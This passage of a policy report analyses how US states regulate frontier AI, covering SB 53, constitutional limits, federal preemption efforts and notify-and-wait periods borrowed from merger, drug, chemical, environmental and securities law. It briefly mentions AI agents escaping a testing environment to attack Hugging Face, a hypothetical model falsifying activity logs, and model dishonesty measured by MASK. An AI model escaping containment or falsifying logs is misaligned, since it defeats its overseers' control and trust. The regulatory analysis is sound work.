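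States would reply that a model is a product. Alder's customers pay for a service that writes software and operates computers, and a state that withholds permission because the model can break into a bank's computers is objecting to what the model does. In 2001 the Second Circuit reasoned similarly about a program for unlocking DVDs. It agreed that the code was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did when run.

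This reply is convincing for hacking but less so for biological weapons. A model that tells a novice how to grow a dangerous virus causes harm by conveying information, so a regulator who blocks the model is partly objecting to the content of what it conveys. The reply is also stronger for a paid service on Alder's own computers than for weights that Alder publishes for free, although no order can retrieve weights once they are published.

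Courts have barely begun to address these questions. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. xAI has challenged a Minnesota ban on AI that turns images of clothed people into realistic nudes. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused to block the law in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm.

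A release standard enforced in court avoids much of the prior restraint problem, because the developer needs no permission to release a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, reports that Anthropic recommended in October 2026 letting California ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. An order against publishing weights could still be a prior restraint, but a judge would have heard the evidence first.

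### One state's rule and the national market

A state approval requirement could affect people who cannot vote in that state. Courts have long read the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce to Congress as an implied limit on state laws, known as the dormant commerce clause. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, and even a neutral law can be struck down if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

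The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and almost all of it comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state may not control conduct outside its borders in this way. Every justice rejected a general rule against laws with such effects, and the producers lost. But four justices thought the producers had alleged a heavy enough burden for the case to continue, and a majority left the balancing test in place.

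*Ross* would help California defend a rule that barred Alder from offering its model to Californians without approval. Alder could still sell everywhere else while it waited for approval, much as a farmer can still sell pork from small pens in Iowa. The earlier 60-day wait cost Alder about $82 million in sales. If all its customers were American and spread evenly by population, Californians would account for about $10 million of that.

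Alder would risk losing the other $72 million only if it could not separate California from the rest of the market. A company can usually block users of an online service by location, at least roughly. But it can't do this with published weights, since anyone in Ohio who downloads them can send them to Los Angeles. An approval requirement for open weights would therefore hold the model back nationwide, and a challenger would have a much better case that the burden was excessive. California would answer that its residents need protection from a pandemic wherever the model was published, and a court might well find that benefit large enough to justify the burden.

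Training is harder for a state to regulate than sales. The California law in *Ross* governed sales inside the state, and the Court distinguished it from laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside a state. California would struggle to justify requiring its approval for a training run in a Texas data centre by a company that sold nothing in California. A disclosure duty is clearly easier to defend under the dormant Commerce Clause, because posting a safety report costs little and delays nobody in other states.

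### The executive order and the Justice Department

Congress can override state AI laws within its constitutional powers, and federal agencies can do so if Congress has given them authority. A president cannot do so alone, but on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to put pressure on states. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the order's premise is that a "patchwork" of state rules impedes innovation more than a minimally burdensome national standard would.

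The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. It also threatened some states' federal broadband funding. States that required disclosure rather than approval could still draw scrutiny, because the order directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel AI companies to report information in violation of the First Amendment.

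The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force in a memo on 9 January 2026 (US Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). On 24 April, in its first challenge to a state AI law since the order, the department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law that dealt with discrimination by AI systems, not frontier safety (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The department relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, an argument that does not obviously apply to a report on biological weapons. Colorado had repealed the law by July (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

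*US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a memo of 13 October made the unit part of a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which also leads the department's work on AI crime. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the department or a developer suing to challenge SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly legislating on AI despite it, and Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month.

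Congress remains the greater threat to state rules. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It could displace disclosure duties as well as approval requirements.

### How much the limits explain

These limits do little to explain why states chose disclosure. The executive order came after Newsom had signed SB 53 and Hochul had proposed using its text. The constitutional doctrines are older, but they did not stop California's legislature from passing a release standard in 2024 or New York's from passing one in 2025. Lawyers trying only to avoid a First Amendment case would also have hesitated to make companies publish risk assessments, given the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decisions.

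The EU also chose not to require approval for frontier models, although it could have done so with much less legal risk than California. EU law protects freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but it lets legislators restrict both where this is proportionate, and the EU already requires approval for new medicines. Its AI rules cover the whole single market, so they don't raise the problem of one state governing the others. The EU and California both had weak evidence and limited staff, and both feared slowing innovation.

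Constitutional law may have had more influence on the wording of the American laws. SB 53 requires only summaries of a developer's assessments, while the voluntary EU code also has signatories justify the remaining risks. If California required this justification, a developer could cite *NetChoice* and argue that the state was forcing it to give an opinion.

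## When a filing makes a developer wait

A legislature can make a company pause before a risky act without creating a licensing system, by requiring it to file a document and then wait a set number of days. US law has done this for decades with large mergers, drug trials and new industrial chemicals. The state AI laws don't require a wait, though some federal proposals from 2026 would. California could add one to SB 53 by changing "before, or concurrently with" to "at least 30 days before" in the clause on transparency reports. Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, would write the same report but might then have to hold the model back for a month.

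The length of the delay would depend on which action must wait for the filing, how long the waiting period lasts, and what the company may do if the regulator hasn't answered by then.

### The act that has to wait

SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, so a developer with an unfinished report can keep training the model and using it internally. The law also requires summaries of internal-use risks on a schedule, but a late summary doesn't make the internal use unlawful.

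Laws in other fields make companies wait before different acts. Two merging companies may sign and announce their agreement during the wait, but they may not close the deal. Under FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, a company may ship a new drug to the doctors running a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, but the doctors may not give it to anyone until the application takes effect. An FDA hold prevents the application from taking effect. A company with a new chemical must wait before manufacturing it commercially, even if the chemical is only for its own factories.

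### Calculating the delay

Let F be the day on which a developer makes a complete filing, R the day on which it would otherwise have released its model, and W the waiting period in days. Then

delay = max(0, F + W − R)

The wait ends on day F + W. If that is later than R, the developer loses the days in between. Otherwise the developer loses no time, and the formula gives zero rather than a negative number.

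Under SB 53, Alder can publish its report on release day, so F equals R, W is zero and the delay is zero. If Alder finished the report five days late, the formula would give a five-day delay, but Alder could end it without anyone else acting.

Now suppose the law imposes a 30-day wait and Alder files on 31 July, 20 days before its planned release on 20 August. Alder may not release the model until 30 August, a delay of 10 days.

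Regulators can often extend a wait. If there is a 20% chance that the regulator adds 90 days to Alder's 10-day delay, the expected delay is 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28 days. Alder will release on either 30 August or 28 November, but the average is useful for estimating costs. If the model would bring in $500 million a year, as in the earlier example, the expected delay postpones about $38 million in sales.

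Filing earlier shrinks the delay, as the table shows for the same 30-day wait and the same chance of an extension.

| Days between filing and planned release | Delay without extension | Delay with extension | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 120 | 48 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 28 |
| 30 | 0 | 90 | 18 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each extra day of notice, up to 30 days, cuts the expected delay by a full day. Beyond 30 days, each extra day cuts it by only a fifth of a day, because the extra notice helps only if the regulator extends the wait. A company that files 48 days ahead, to match the average wait, still faces an expected delay of about 14 days.

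A company can't file before it has the information the filing must contain. If Alder's final safety tests end on 10 August and the law requires their results, a 30-day wait runs until 9 September, 20 days after the planned release. If the law required only a description of the tests, Alder could file in the spring and lose no time. The contents of the filing can therefore matter as much as the length of the wait. The law would also have to state whether new results restart the wait, or companies would file early drafts and correct them later.

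The regulator may also have some control over F. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) screens each notice about a new chemical and starts its 90-day review only when it acknowledges that the notice is complete, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The FDA's 30 days, by contrast, start when it receives an application. An agency that decides when the review period starts can delay a company even under a law that lets the company proceed if the agency doesn't respond, unless the law also limits the time for checking completeness.

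R should be the release date the developer would have chosen without the law. That date is hard to observe because developers who are used to a 30-day wait will announce dates that allow for it, and every release will seem to be on time.

### When the regulator doesn't answer

If a company may proceed when the regulator doesn't respond, the wait has a maximum length, and the company can avoid any delay by filing early enough. If the company must have an answer first, the wait lasts as long as the regulator takes, and filing early doesn't guarantee a release date. A statute can still set a deadline for the regulator's answer, but the company may not proceed just because the regulator misses it.

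The default also affects how an overworked agency behaves. If a product can go ahead unless the agency objects within 30 days, the agency has to sort its filings quickly and concentrate on the few that look dangerous, and it will miss some. If the product can't go ahead without approval, the agency has less need to hurry, and its officials may expect more blame for a disaster they approved than for a useful product they delayed. Securities registration and environmental review also use filings to hold up private projects, but mergers, drug trials and chemicals offer a clearer comparison because their waiting periods initially last 30 or 90 days and their defaults differ.

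### Mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before closing most large mergers. Before the act, companies often closed a deal before officials had studied it, and courts were then reluctant to break up the merged company, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Supporters of waiting periods for AI can make a similar argument about publishing model weights, which is even harder to undo than a merger.

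Companies that file for a merger normally wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. Before the wait ends, the agency in charge can issue a "second request" for documents and data. The companies must then wait until both have substantially complied, and usually another 30 days. If the agency takes no action by then, they may close the deal. An agency that wants to block a deal has to persuade a judge. Of two medical-device mergers the FTC challenged in 2025, it won a court order against one and lost its case against the other, though the second lawsuit still led the companies to sell part of a business.

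Companies reported 2,006 deals in the year to September 2025. The agencies could have issued second requests in 1,944 of them and did so in 41, or 2.1%. If Alder's risk of a 90-day extension were 2.1% instead of 20%, its expected delay after filing 20 days early would be about 12 days rather than 28. The delay from a real second request has no fixed length, though, because the last 30 days start only once the companies have handed over enough material, which can take months.

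Agencies can also shorten the wait by granting requests for early termination. They granted 80% of these requests in fiscal year 2016, none in 2023 and 29% in 2025. The ordinary statutory waiting period was 30 days throughout, so the actual wait depended a good deal on who ran the agencies.

A 30-day first review is useful only if officials can tell from the filing where to look. The FTC introduced a longer merger filing form in February 2025, partly so that its staff could screen deals within the initial waiting period. A federal court in Texas struck down the form a year later, and the agencies went back to accepting the earlier one, which they consider inadequate for modern mergers.

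A company that closes a deal too early can be fined up to $53,088 a day. A fine of that size would not keep a frontier model off the market. Alder's new model would earn about $1.4 million a day, so Alder could pay each day's fine from about an hour's sales. An AI law with a waiting period would need much larger penalties or would have to let courts order compliance.

### Drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first file an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the agency allows the trial to begin, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011) has not changed since. The FDA's drug centre received 1,960 such applications in 2025, 1,210 commercial and 750 for research,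 according to its *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*.

Holds are much more common than second requests in merger cases, at least for biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies. The FDA put 26% of those applications on hold in fiscal year 2021, and the share later fell to 22%, according to *FDA official offers insights* from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. That is close to the 20% in Alder's example. During a hold, however, the FDA's silence no longer allows the trial to go ahead. The company must answer the agency's objections and then wait for its permission.

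The same regulations require prior approval for trials of emergency treatments on patients who are unconscious and can't consent. Researchers need written authorisation from the FDA before they begin, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules. The FDA has the same 30-day deadline as for an ordinary trial, but if it is late, the trial can't start. The regulations reserve this stricter default for people who can't protect themselves by refusing. Frontier AI law could make a similar distinction, for instance by letting most models go on sale if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days, but requiring a decision on those that fail a test for biological weapons risk.

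### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 provides the closest thing to an experiment on the default when a regulator does not act. It requires anyone planning to make a new chemical in the United States to notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance. Until June 2016, a company could start production after the 90 days if the EPA had not acted. Congress then amended the law so that the EPA must make a finding about each chemical's risks before production can begin. If the EPA misses the 90-day deadline, it must refund the company's fee, according to its *Day 90 Report* (2016), but the company must still wait for the finding.

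Evidence on review times before 2016 is thin. The EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* counts filings and outcomes but not the time each review took. According to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency "dropped" about 80% of new chemicals from further review and let them go to market. Bloomberg Law's *New Chemicals Under New TSCA* (2018), an article by lawyers and advisers at a firm active in chemical regulation, says the EPA took the deadline seriously and missed it by mistake only a few times. One contributor had run the EPA office responsible for the reviews, so he knew the process well but had reason to describe it favorably.

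Some reviews under the old law did last longer than 90 days. When the amendment took effect, the EPA had 334 open cases, and in 199 of them (60%) the company had already agreed to pause the review period. That figure overstates the share of all reviews that ran late, because easy cases closed within weeks while hard ones stayed open.

The figures from after the change are much better documented. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* reports how long the EPA took to complete reviews of ordinary new-chemical notices.

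| Year the EPA completed the review | 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | 181 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, from 22 June | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| 2022, to 16 May | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The good result for 2016 is misleading because the EPA restarted the clock for pending cases in June, and hardly any review could have lasted more than 180 days by December.

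Reviews are still slow. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports a backlog of 571 filings on 1 June 2026, only slightly below the 584 in January. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), from the industry's trade association, the American Chemistry Council, reports that 453 new chemicals were under full review in late May. Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year.

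### How much of the slowdown the default explains

Besides changing the default, Congress in 2016 required the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical instead of about a fifth of them, which the agency estimates increased its workload fivefold. The EPA also had to consider uses that the company didn't intend but that the agency could reasonably foresee, and to act when it lacked enough information to judge. It restarted more than a hundred reviews at once. EPA officials told GAO that the main problem was a lack of staff and expertise, and the agency estimated that its new-chemicals programme had half the resources it needed.

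The amended law also requires a finding before companies can sell new microorganisms, such as yeast for making biofuel. According to the same GAO data, the EPA completed at least 73% of its microorganism reviews within 90 days in every year from 2017 to 2021, and 97% in 2021. It completed only 13 to 40 of these reviews a year, and microbes may be easier to assess. But the reviews had the same deadline, and companies likewise couldn't proceed if the EPA made no decision, so requiring a decision doesn't by itself cause years of delay. It does mean that when an agency falls behind for other reasons, the company has to wait.

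Industry and environmental groups disagree about who is to blame for the delays. *Myths and Facts on the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, from the Environmental Defense Fund and three other groups, found that all 278 cases delayed for more than a year by April 2025 were waiting for some action by the company. In 78 of them, the company disputed the EPA's assessment, and in another 75 the two sides were negotiating an order. It seems unfair to blame only one party for a dispute. That same month, the EPA counted 427 active notices, of which 136 were with the companies and 291 were with the agency. But companies do cause some of the delay by sending basic information halfway through a review, which forces the EPA to repeat its work.

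The EPA told GAO that it hardly ever misses the deadline because companies nearly always agree to suspend it. Under the old law, a company that refused could force the EPA either to act or to let the chemical through. Now a company that refuses gets its fee back at best, and it still can't start production. An AI law could have the same weakness if developers can "voluntarily" suspend the deadline but can't release a model until the regulator acts. The statutory deadline would then give them little idea of how long they will have to wait.

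The longer reviews did change what happened to chemicals. Of the 1,201 ordinary notices that the EPA decided between June 2016 and May 2022, it attached restrictions to 655, or 55%, such as limits on use or protection for workers. It blocked 13 until the companies did more testing, and it banned none. Under the old law, about 13% of notices had ended in regulation or withdrawal, according to the Bloomberg Law article. EDF argues that the old 90-day default let dangerous chemicals onto the market, including PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that persist in the environment. The Bloomberg Law article argued that the EPA was now restricting chemicals because of far-fetched risks. Both could be right, since probably only some of the restrictions were necessary.

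Companies also file fewer notices. Ordinary notices fell from 589 in fiscal year 2015 to 167 in 2024. The longer wait is a likely cause, but so is a steep fee increase in 2018. Applications under an exemption for small quantities, which has a 30-day review, fell less, from about 400 to 234, and now outnumber ordinary notices. Makers of new chemicals have reason to prefer the shorter review even if it limits how much they can produce. AI developers would have a similar reason to keep a model just below a compute threshold, or to describe a new model as a minor update.

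Chemicals already on the market do not face this wait. Some manufacturers told GAO that delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. This can be a safety problem when a company designed the new chemical to replace a more toxic one. A hold on a new AI model would likewise leave customers using its predecessor, which might have weaker safeguards.

Congress is again debating whether chemicals should be approved by default. Senator Alex Padilla objected that a 2026 draft bill would allow this when an understaffed EPA missed its deadline, and a witness compared that with the 1976 law. However, JD Supra's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* finds that the draft would let chemicals reach the market this way only through one special pathway.

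### Waiting before training, internal use or release

A legislature that wanted a waiting period for AI would have to choose which step to delay, such as training, internal use or release. Alder starts training on 1 March, its engineers begin using the model for everyday work on 1 June, and the company plans to release it on 20 August. The table shows what a 30-day notify-and-wait rule would involve at each step.

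| Act that has to wait | Last filing date without delay | What the regulator can examine | What Alder can do while it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 January | Plans, security measures and forecasts of the model's abilities | Use and sell its older models |
| Internal use | 2 May | Tests of an unfinished model | Continue training |
| Release | 21 July | Tests of a nearly finished model and seven weeks of internal use | Use the model internally and train the next one |

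A wait before training is the easiest to plan for. Developers book computing time months ahead, so Alder could probably file in January without delaying training. But the regulator would know least at this point, because the model wouldn't exist yet. It could check whether Alder had secured its data centre against theft, but not whether the model would lie to its developers. The best evidence about the model's abilities would be tests of earlier models and Alder's forecast.

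Delays before training can also add up. If each training run must wait 10 days to start and depends on the previous run, the fourth generation of models arrives 40 days late. A 10-day wait before each release makes every release 10 days late but does not have to slow the development of later models. Developers would therefore have more reason to oppose a wait before training than an equally long wait before release.

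A wait before internal use would cover theft, sabotage by the model and other dangers that can arise inside the company. But it is hard to define when use begins. Alder's engineers have to run the model to test it, and a test in which it writes software for two days looks much like ordinary work. SB 1047 dealt with this by exempting training and evaluation from its ban. Such an exemption is hard to avoid, but testing can be dangerous too, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a testing environment. The model also changes throughout training, so a law would have to specify whether each new version needs another filing. A 30-day wait for every weekly version would make ordinary development impossible.

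Some merging companies have in effect combined before they were allowed to. In one recent case, two oil companies under common management took over significant parts of a third company's daily operations before closing their $1.4 billion purchase of it. The FTC treated this as a breach of the waiting period, and the three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, according to the FTC's annual report. A regulator could similarly judge Alder by what its engineers were doing with the model, whether or not the company called it testing. It would need access to Alder's internal records to find out.

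A wait before release gives the regulator the best evidence. It also directly addresses misuse by customers, such as getting help with a biological weapon, because outsiders don't yet have access to the model. If Alder publishes the weights, the period before release may be the last time a wait can work.

Suppose Alder files on 21 July and the regulator, worried about the falsified activity logs of 10 August, extends the wait by 90 days. The release moves from 20 August to 18 November. By 20 August Alder's engineers have already used the model for 80 days, and a rule limited to release doesn't stop them from using it for another 90. They can have it write their code, design experiments and produce training data for its successor. If Alder starts its next training run on 1 September, they can use the held model for that too. When the hold ends, the company may have a more capable model in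 internal use that no regulator has seen.

This would follow from adding a waiting period to SB 53's existing wording, which doesn't treat internal use as deployment. During the hold, Alder could share the model with partners, as long as the main purpose was to develop or evaluate it. Judging from the logs, Alder's own systems may be in danger, but the hold would apply to everyone except the people already working with the model.

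A hold on release would still put pressure on development. Alder would lose about $123 million in sales over the 90 days, which might make it harder to pay for the next training run, and investors might insist on fixing the problem before that run. A richer developer would feel less of this pressure. It could even shift chips reserved for customers to research, which might make its next model ready sooner than it would have been without the hold.

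## Who judges a disclosure and who can stop a release

Suppose California amends SB 53 so that Alder must file its transparency report 30 days before it releases a model. Alder plans to release on 20 August, but its safety tests won't end until 10 August. On 21 July it files a two-page document with the model's name, its languages and a statement that the company takes catastrophic risk seriously. If any document counts as a report, the 30 days end on 20 August and Alder releases on time. Alder would control the filing date F in the delay formula from the previous section, and a company that controls F can always reduce the delay to zero.

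Whether the two-page report can delay the release depends on what the law counts as an adequate report, who decides whether this one qualifies, and what Alder may do in the meantime. A detailed standard has little effect if Alder judges its own report, and an official with the power to reject the report can't delay the release if Alder may sell the model during the review. Older laws on environmental review, share sales and chemicals have addressed the same problem for decades, with quite different results.

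### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to write a detailed statement before they take a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Building a highway or letting a private company drill on federal land can count. The agency must describe the expected effects and the alternatives, but it doesn't have to choose the least harmful one.

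In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the National Environmental Policy Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service had decided to permit a ski resort in a national forest in Washington state. Opponents argued that it first needed a complete plan for limiting the damage, including the harm to a herd of mule deer. The Court disagreed, and said the act would have allowed the service to approve the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd.

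Courts have halted many projects under the act, although it appears to require only disclosure. The act has no clause on lawsuits, so opponents rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a federal court set aside an agency's unlawful decision. If the study behind a permit is inadequate, the court can cancel the permit, and a company that needs it can't build. In April 1970 a federal judge blocked the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline, partly because the Interior Department had not written the required statement. The department then wrote one several volumes long. A separate dispute over the width of the route added to the delay. Congress ended the litigation in November 1973 with a law that allowed the pipeline without further environmental review.

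The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the act, published figures in 2020 on 1,276 environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2018. The average time from the notice that opened a study to the final decision was 4.5 years, and the median was 3.5. A quarter took more than six years. These figures overstate the delay the act causes, because some projects would have spent part of that time raising money or waiting for other permits. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023, which agencies can extend. A project can't go ahead just because an agency misses the deadline, though the project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new deadline.

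Agencies spend some of those years protecting their studies against lawsuits. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court made such lawsuits harder to win. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after a study of about 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not fully examined the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It told judges to defer to agencies on how broad and deep a study should be, and held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects. It also said that a flawed study doesn't by itself justify cancelling an approval unless the agency might have decided differently with a better one.

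The decision kept the duty to write a statement, but it made judges less likely to find a statement inadequate and less likely to stop a project when they do. The requirement should therefore cause less delay now.

California couldn't get a similar result by copying the environmental act's rules on content into SB 53. The act delays private projects because they already need a federal permit or federal money, which a court can take away. A frontier model needs no permit, so a court that found Alder's transparency report inadequate would have no permit to cancel.

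### Share sales

With some exemptions, the Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to sell shares to the public until its registration statement, which describes its business, finances and risks, has taken effect. Because the Act restricts the sale directly, it doesn't depend on a separate permit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't judge whether the shares are a good investment, so a company can sell shares in a hopeless business if it describes the business accurately.

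Under the statute's notify-and-wait rule, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing, and an amendment normally restarts the count. In practice, most companies selling shares for the first time add a sentence to the filing, known as a delaying amendment, that postpones the effective date until the SEC agrees. The SEC's staff send comments and the company revises the document until the staff have no more questions. Companies accept the delay because they usually set the share price at the last moment, and because selling shares on a statement the staff have not finished reviewing risks trouble later.

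The SEC can refuse to let a registration statement take effect if it is incomplete or inaccurate on its face. It can also issue a stop order suspending a statement that contains a materially false or misleading claim, even after the statement has taken effect. The company is entitled to notice and a hearing in both cases. Buyers can also enforce the act by suing for a refund if the company sold them shares without an effective registration statement.

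The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 showed that the 20-day default still works. Most of the SEC's staff were on leave, so companies could not get the usual agreement. The SEC said it would not object if companies left the final price out of a statement that took effect automatically. Several companies then dropped the delaying amendment and let the 20 days run, including Navan, a business travel firm whose shares started trading at the end of October.

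According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned in its amended registration statement of 10 November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic could not sell shares to the public until that statement took effect, but it could release a new model on the day it published the model's transparency report.

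### Chemicals in the European Union

REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, has an article headed "No data, no market". A company may not make or import a tonne or more of a substance per year until it has registered the substance with the European Chemicals Agency. The registration must include data on the substance's properties and safe use, and larger volumes require more tests.

The agency normally has three weeks to confirm that a company's file is complete. The regulation expressly excludes the quality and adequacy of the data from this first check. If the agency raises no objection within the three weeks, the company may start production. A company could therefore pass by answering every field, even if several answers were poor.

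The agency checks quality later, and only for some files. The regulation required it to examine at least 5% of the registrations in each volume band until the EU raised the minimum to 20% in 2020. The agency has found important gaps in most of the files it examined, although it tended to choose doubtful ones. A company can usually keep selling a chemical while the agency argues with it about missing tests. REACH is therefore better at keeping out chemicals with no file than chemicals with a bad one. US reviews of new chemicals have the opposite weakness, because a company must wait for the EPA's finding on the risks even if the chemical is safe.

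### The parts that make a filing hold something up

Each of these laws sets a standard of adequacy, assigns a reviewer, prohibits action until the review is complete, and gives someone the right to enforce that prohibition. The table compares them with SB 53.

| Law | What counts as adequate | Who judges it | What has to wait | Who can enforce this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Environmental Policy Act | A reasonable study of effects and alternatives | The agency, then a court | The federal decision and any project that needs it | People and groups the project would harm |
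| Securities Act | All required facts, with nothing materially misleading | SEC staff | The sale of shares | The SEC and buyers |
| REACH | Every required item is in the file | The chemicals agency | Production and import | National authorities |
| SB 53 | The listed subjects and summaries | Nobody before release | Release, until the developer publishes its own report | The Attorney General, through penalties |

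Removing one part of an approval requirement can be enough to end the delay. Since 2005, the SEC has let large, established companies' registration statements take effect as soon as the companies file them. The same standard still applies, the SEC can still issue a stop order, and buyers can still sue.

SB 53 has no reviewer before release, and the developer controls the only thing that has to happen first.

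### Why a fine may not delay a release

In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished between two kinds of legal rule. One lets a person take something if he pays a price set by the state, while the other forbids him to take it without the owner's consent. This distinction explains much of the difference between fines and court orders. A fixed fine can work like the first kind of rule even if the legislature meant it as a punishment.

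Suppose Alder skips the two weeks of outside testing that its framework promises. Its new model should bring in $500 million a year, so releasing it 14 days early brings forward about $19 million in sales. The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Alder would pay it only after the Attorney General had sued and won, and the model would stay on the market throughout. Alder's profit on those sales would be less than $19 million, and it would have made most of them later anyway, but beating a competitor to market could be worth more than two weeks' revenue.

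A large enough fine can change this calculation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that SB 1047 would have set the maximum fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used for training. If Alder had spent $300 million on that computing, it would have risked a $30 million fine by skipping the tests. Many companies would wait two weeks to avoid that. But the decision would still be Alder's, and it might skip the tests anyway if it thought the state was unlikely to find out.

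An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. If a judge orders Alder not to release the model before the tests are finished, Alder can't avoid the order by paying a penalty in advance. California's penalties for disobeying such an order can be small, up to $6,000 a day under its Unfair Competition Law. But a judge can also hold the responsible executives in contempt and jail them, and few large companies openly defy a court.

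Judges don't grant injunctions automatically. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions that lower courts had imposed on US Navy sonar training off California to protect whales. It didn't decide whether the Navy should have written a full environmental statement first, because it thought the need for realistic training outweighed the harm either way. A developer could similarly argue that the public needs its model to find security flaws before criminals do.

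To stop a release, a court would also have to grant an injunction beforehand, but under SB 53 the Attorney General might not see the transparency report until the day of release.

### xAI's framework

Charlie Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, uses xAI in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) to illustrate how little SB 53 requires of a company's framework. He thinks the law's light touch is mostly a good thing, but he finds that xAI complies by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. He thinks California has no realistic way to make xAI publish as much as its competitors do.

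Bullock wrote just over five months after SB 53 took effect, so he was probably describing xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December. It states that it complies with SB 53 and sets two numerical conditions for release. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, xAI relied on training and instructing its models to refuse clearly criminal requests.

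xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the version that took effect on 30 June, has neither number. It describes more steps, including risk modelling, monitoring after release and a yearly assessment, and takes much of its vocabulary from the EU code. xAI now commits to releasing a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The framework refers to risk tiers and safety margins but doesn't specify where they are set.

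The newer framework is broader but harder to violate. If xAI had released a model in February that lied 55% of the time on MASK, it would have breached its own framework, and the Attorney General could have sued. By July, the framework no longer had a numerical limit, so xAI could have judged the same score acceptable. Removing such a limit weakens the developer's duty to follow its own framework.

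SB 53 leaves room for vague disclosures, because a developer must describe how it defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't have to publish the thresholds themselves. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish a "compliant document". A framework that left out one of the ten required subjects would clearly break the law, and a court might decide that a sentence is too vague to count as a description. But no court is known to have ruled on that question, and the penalty would not stop a release.

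Commentators disagree about how much SB 53 achieves. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent", when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. That goes a little too far, since the law also requires summaries of test results and penalises companies that ignore their own frameworks. A Lawfare article is more positive, arguing that the law compels transparency from developers, such as xAI, that had not followed the best safety practices. Both can be right, because a law can make a reluctant company publish a document without ensuring that the document is good.

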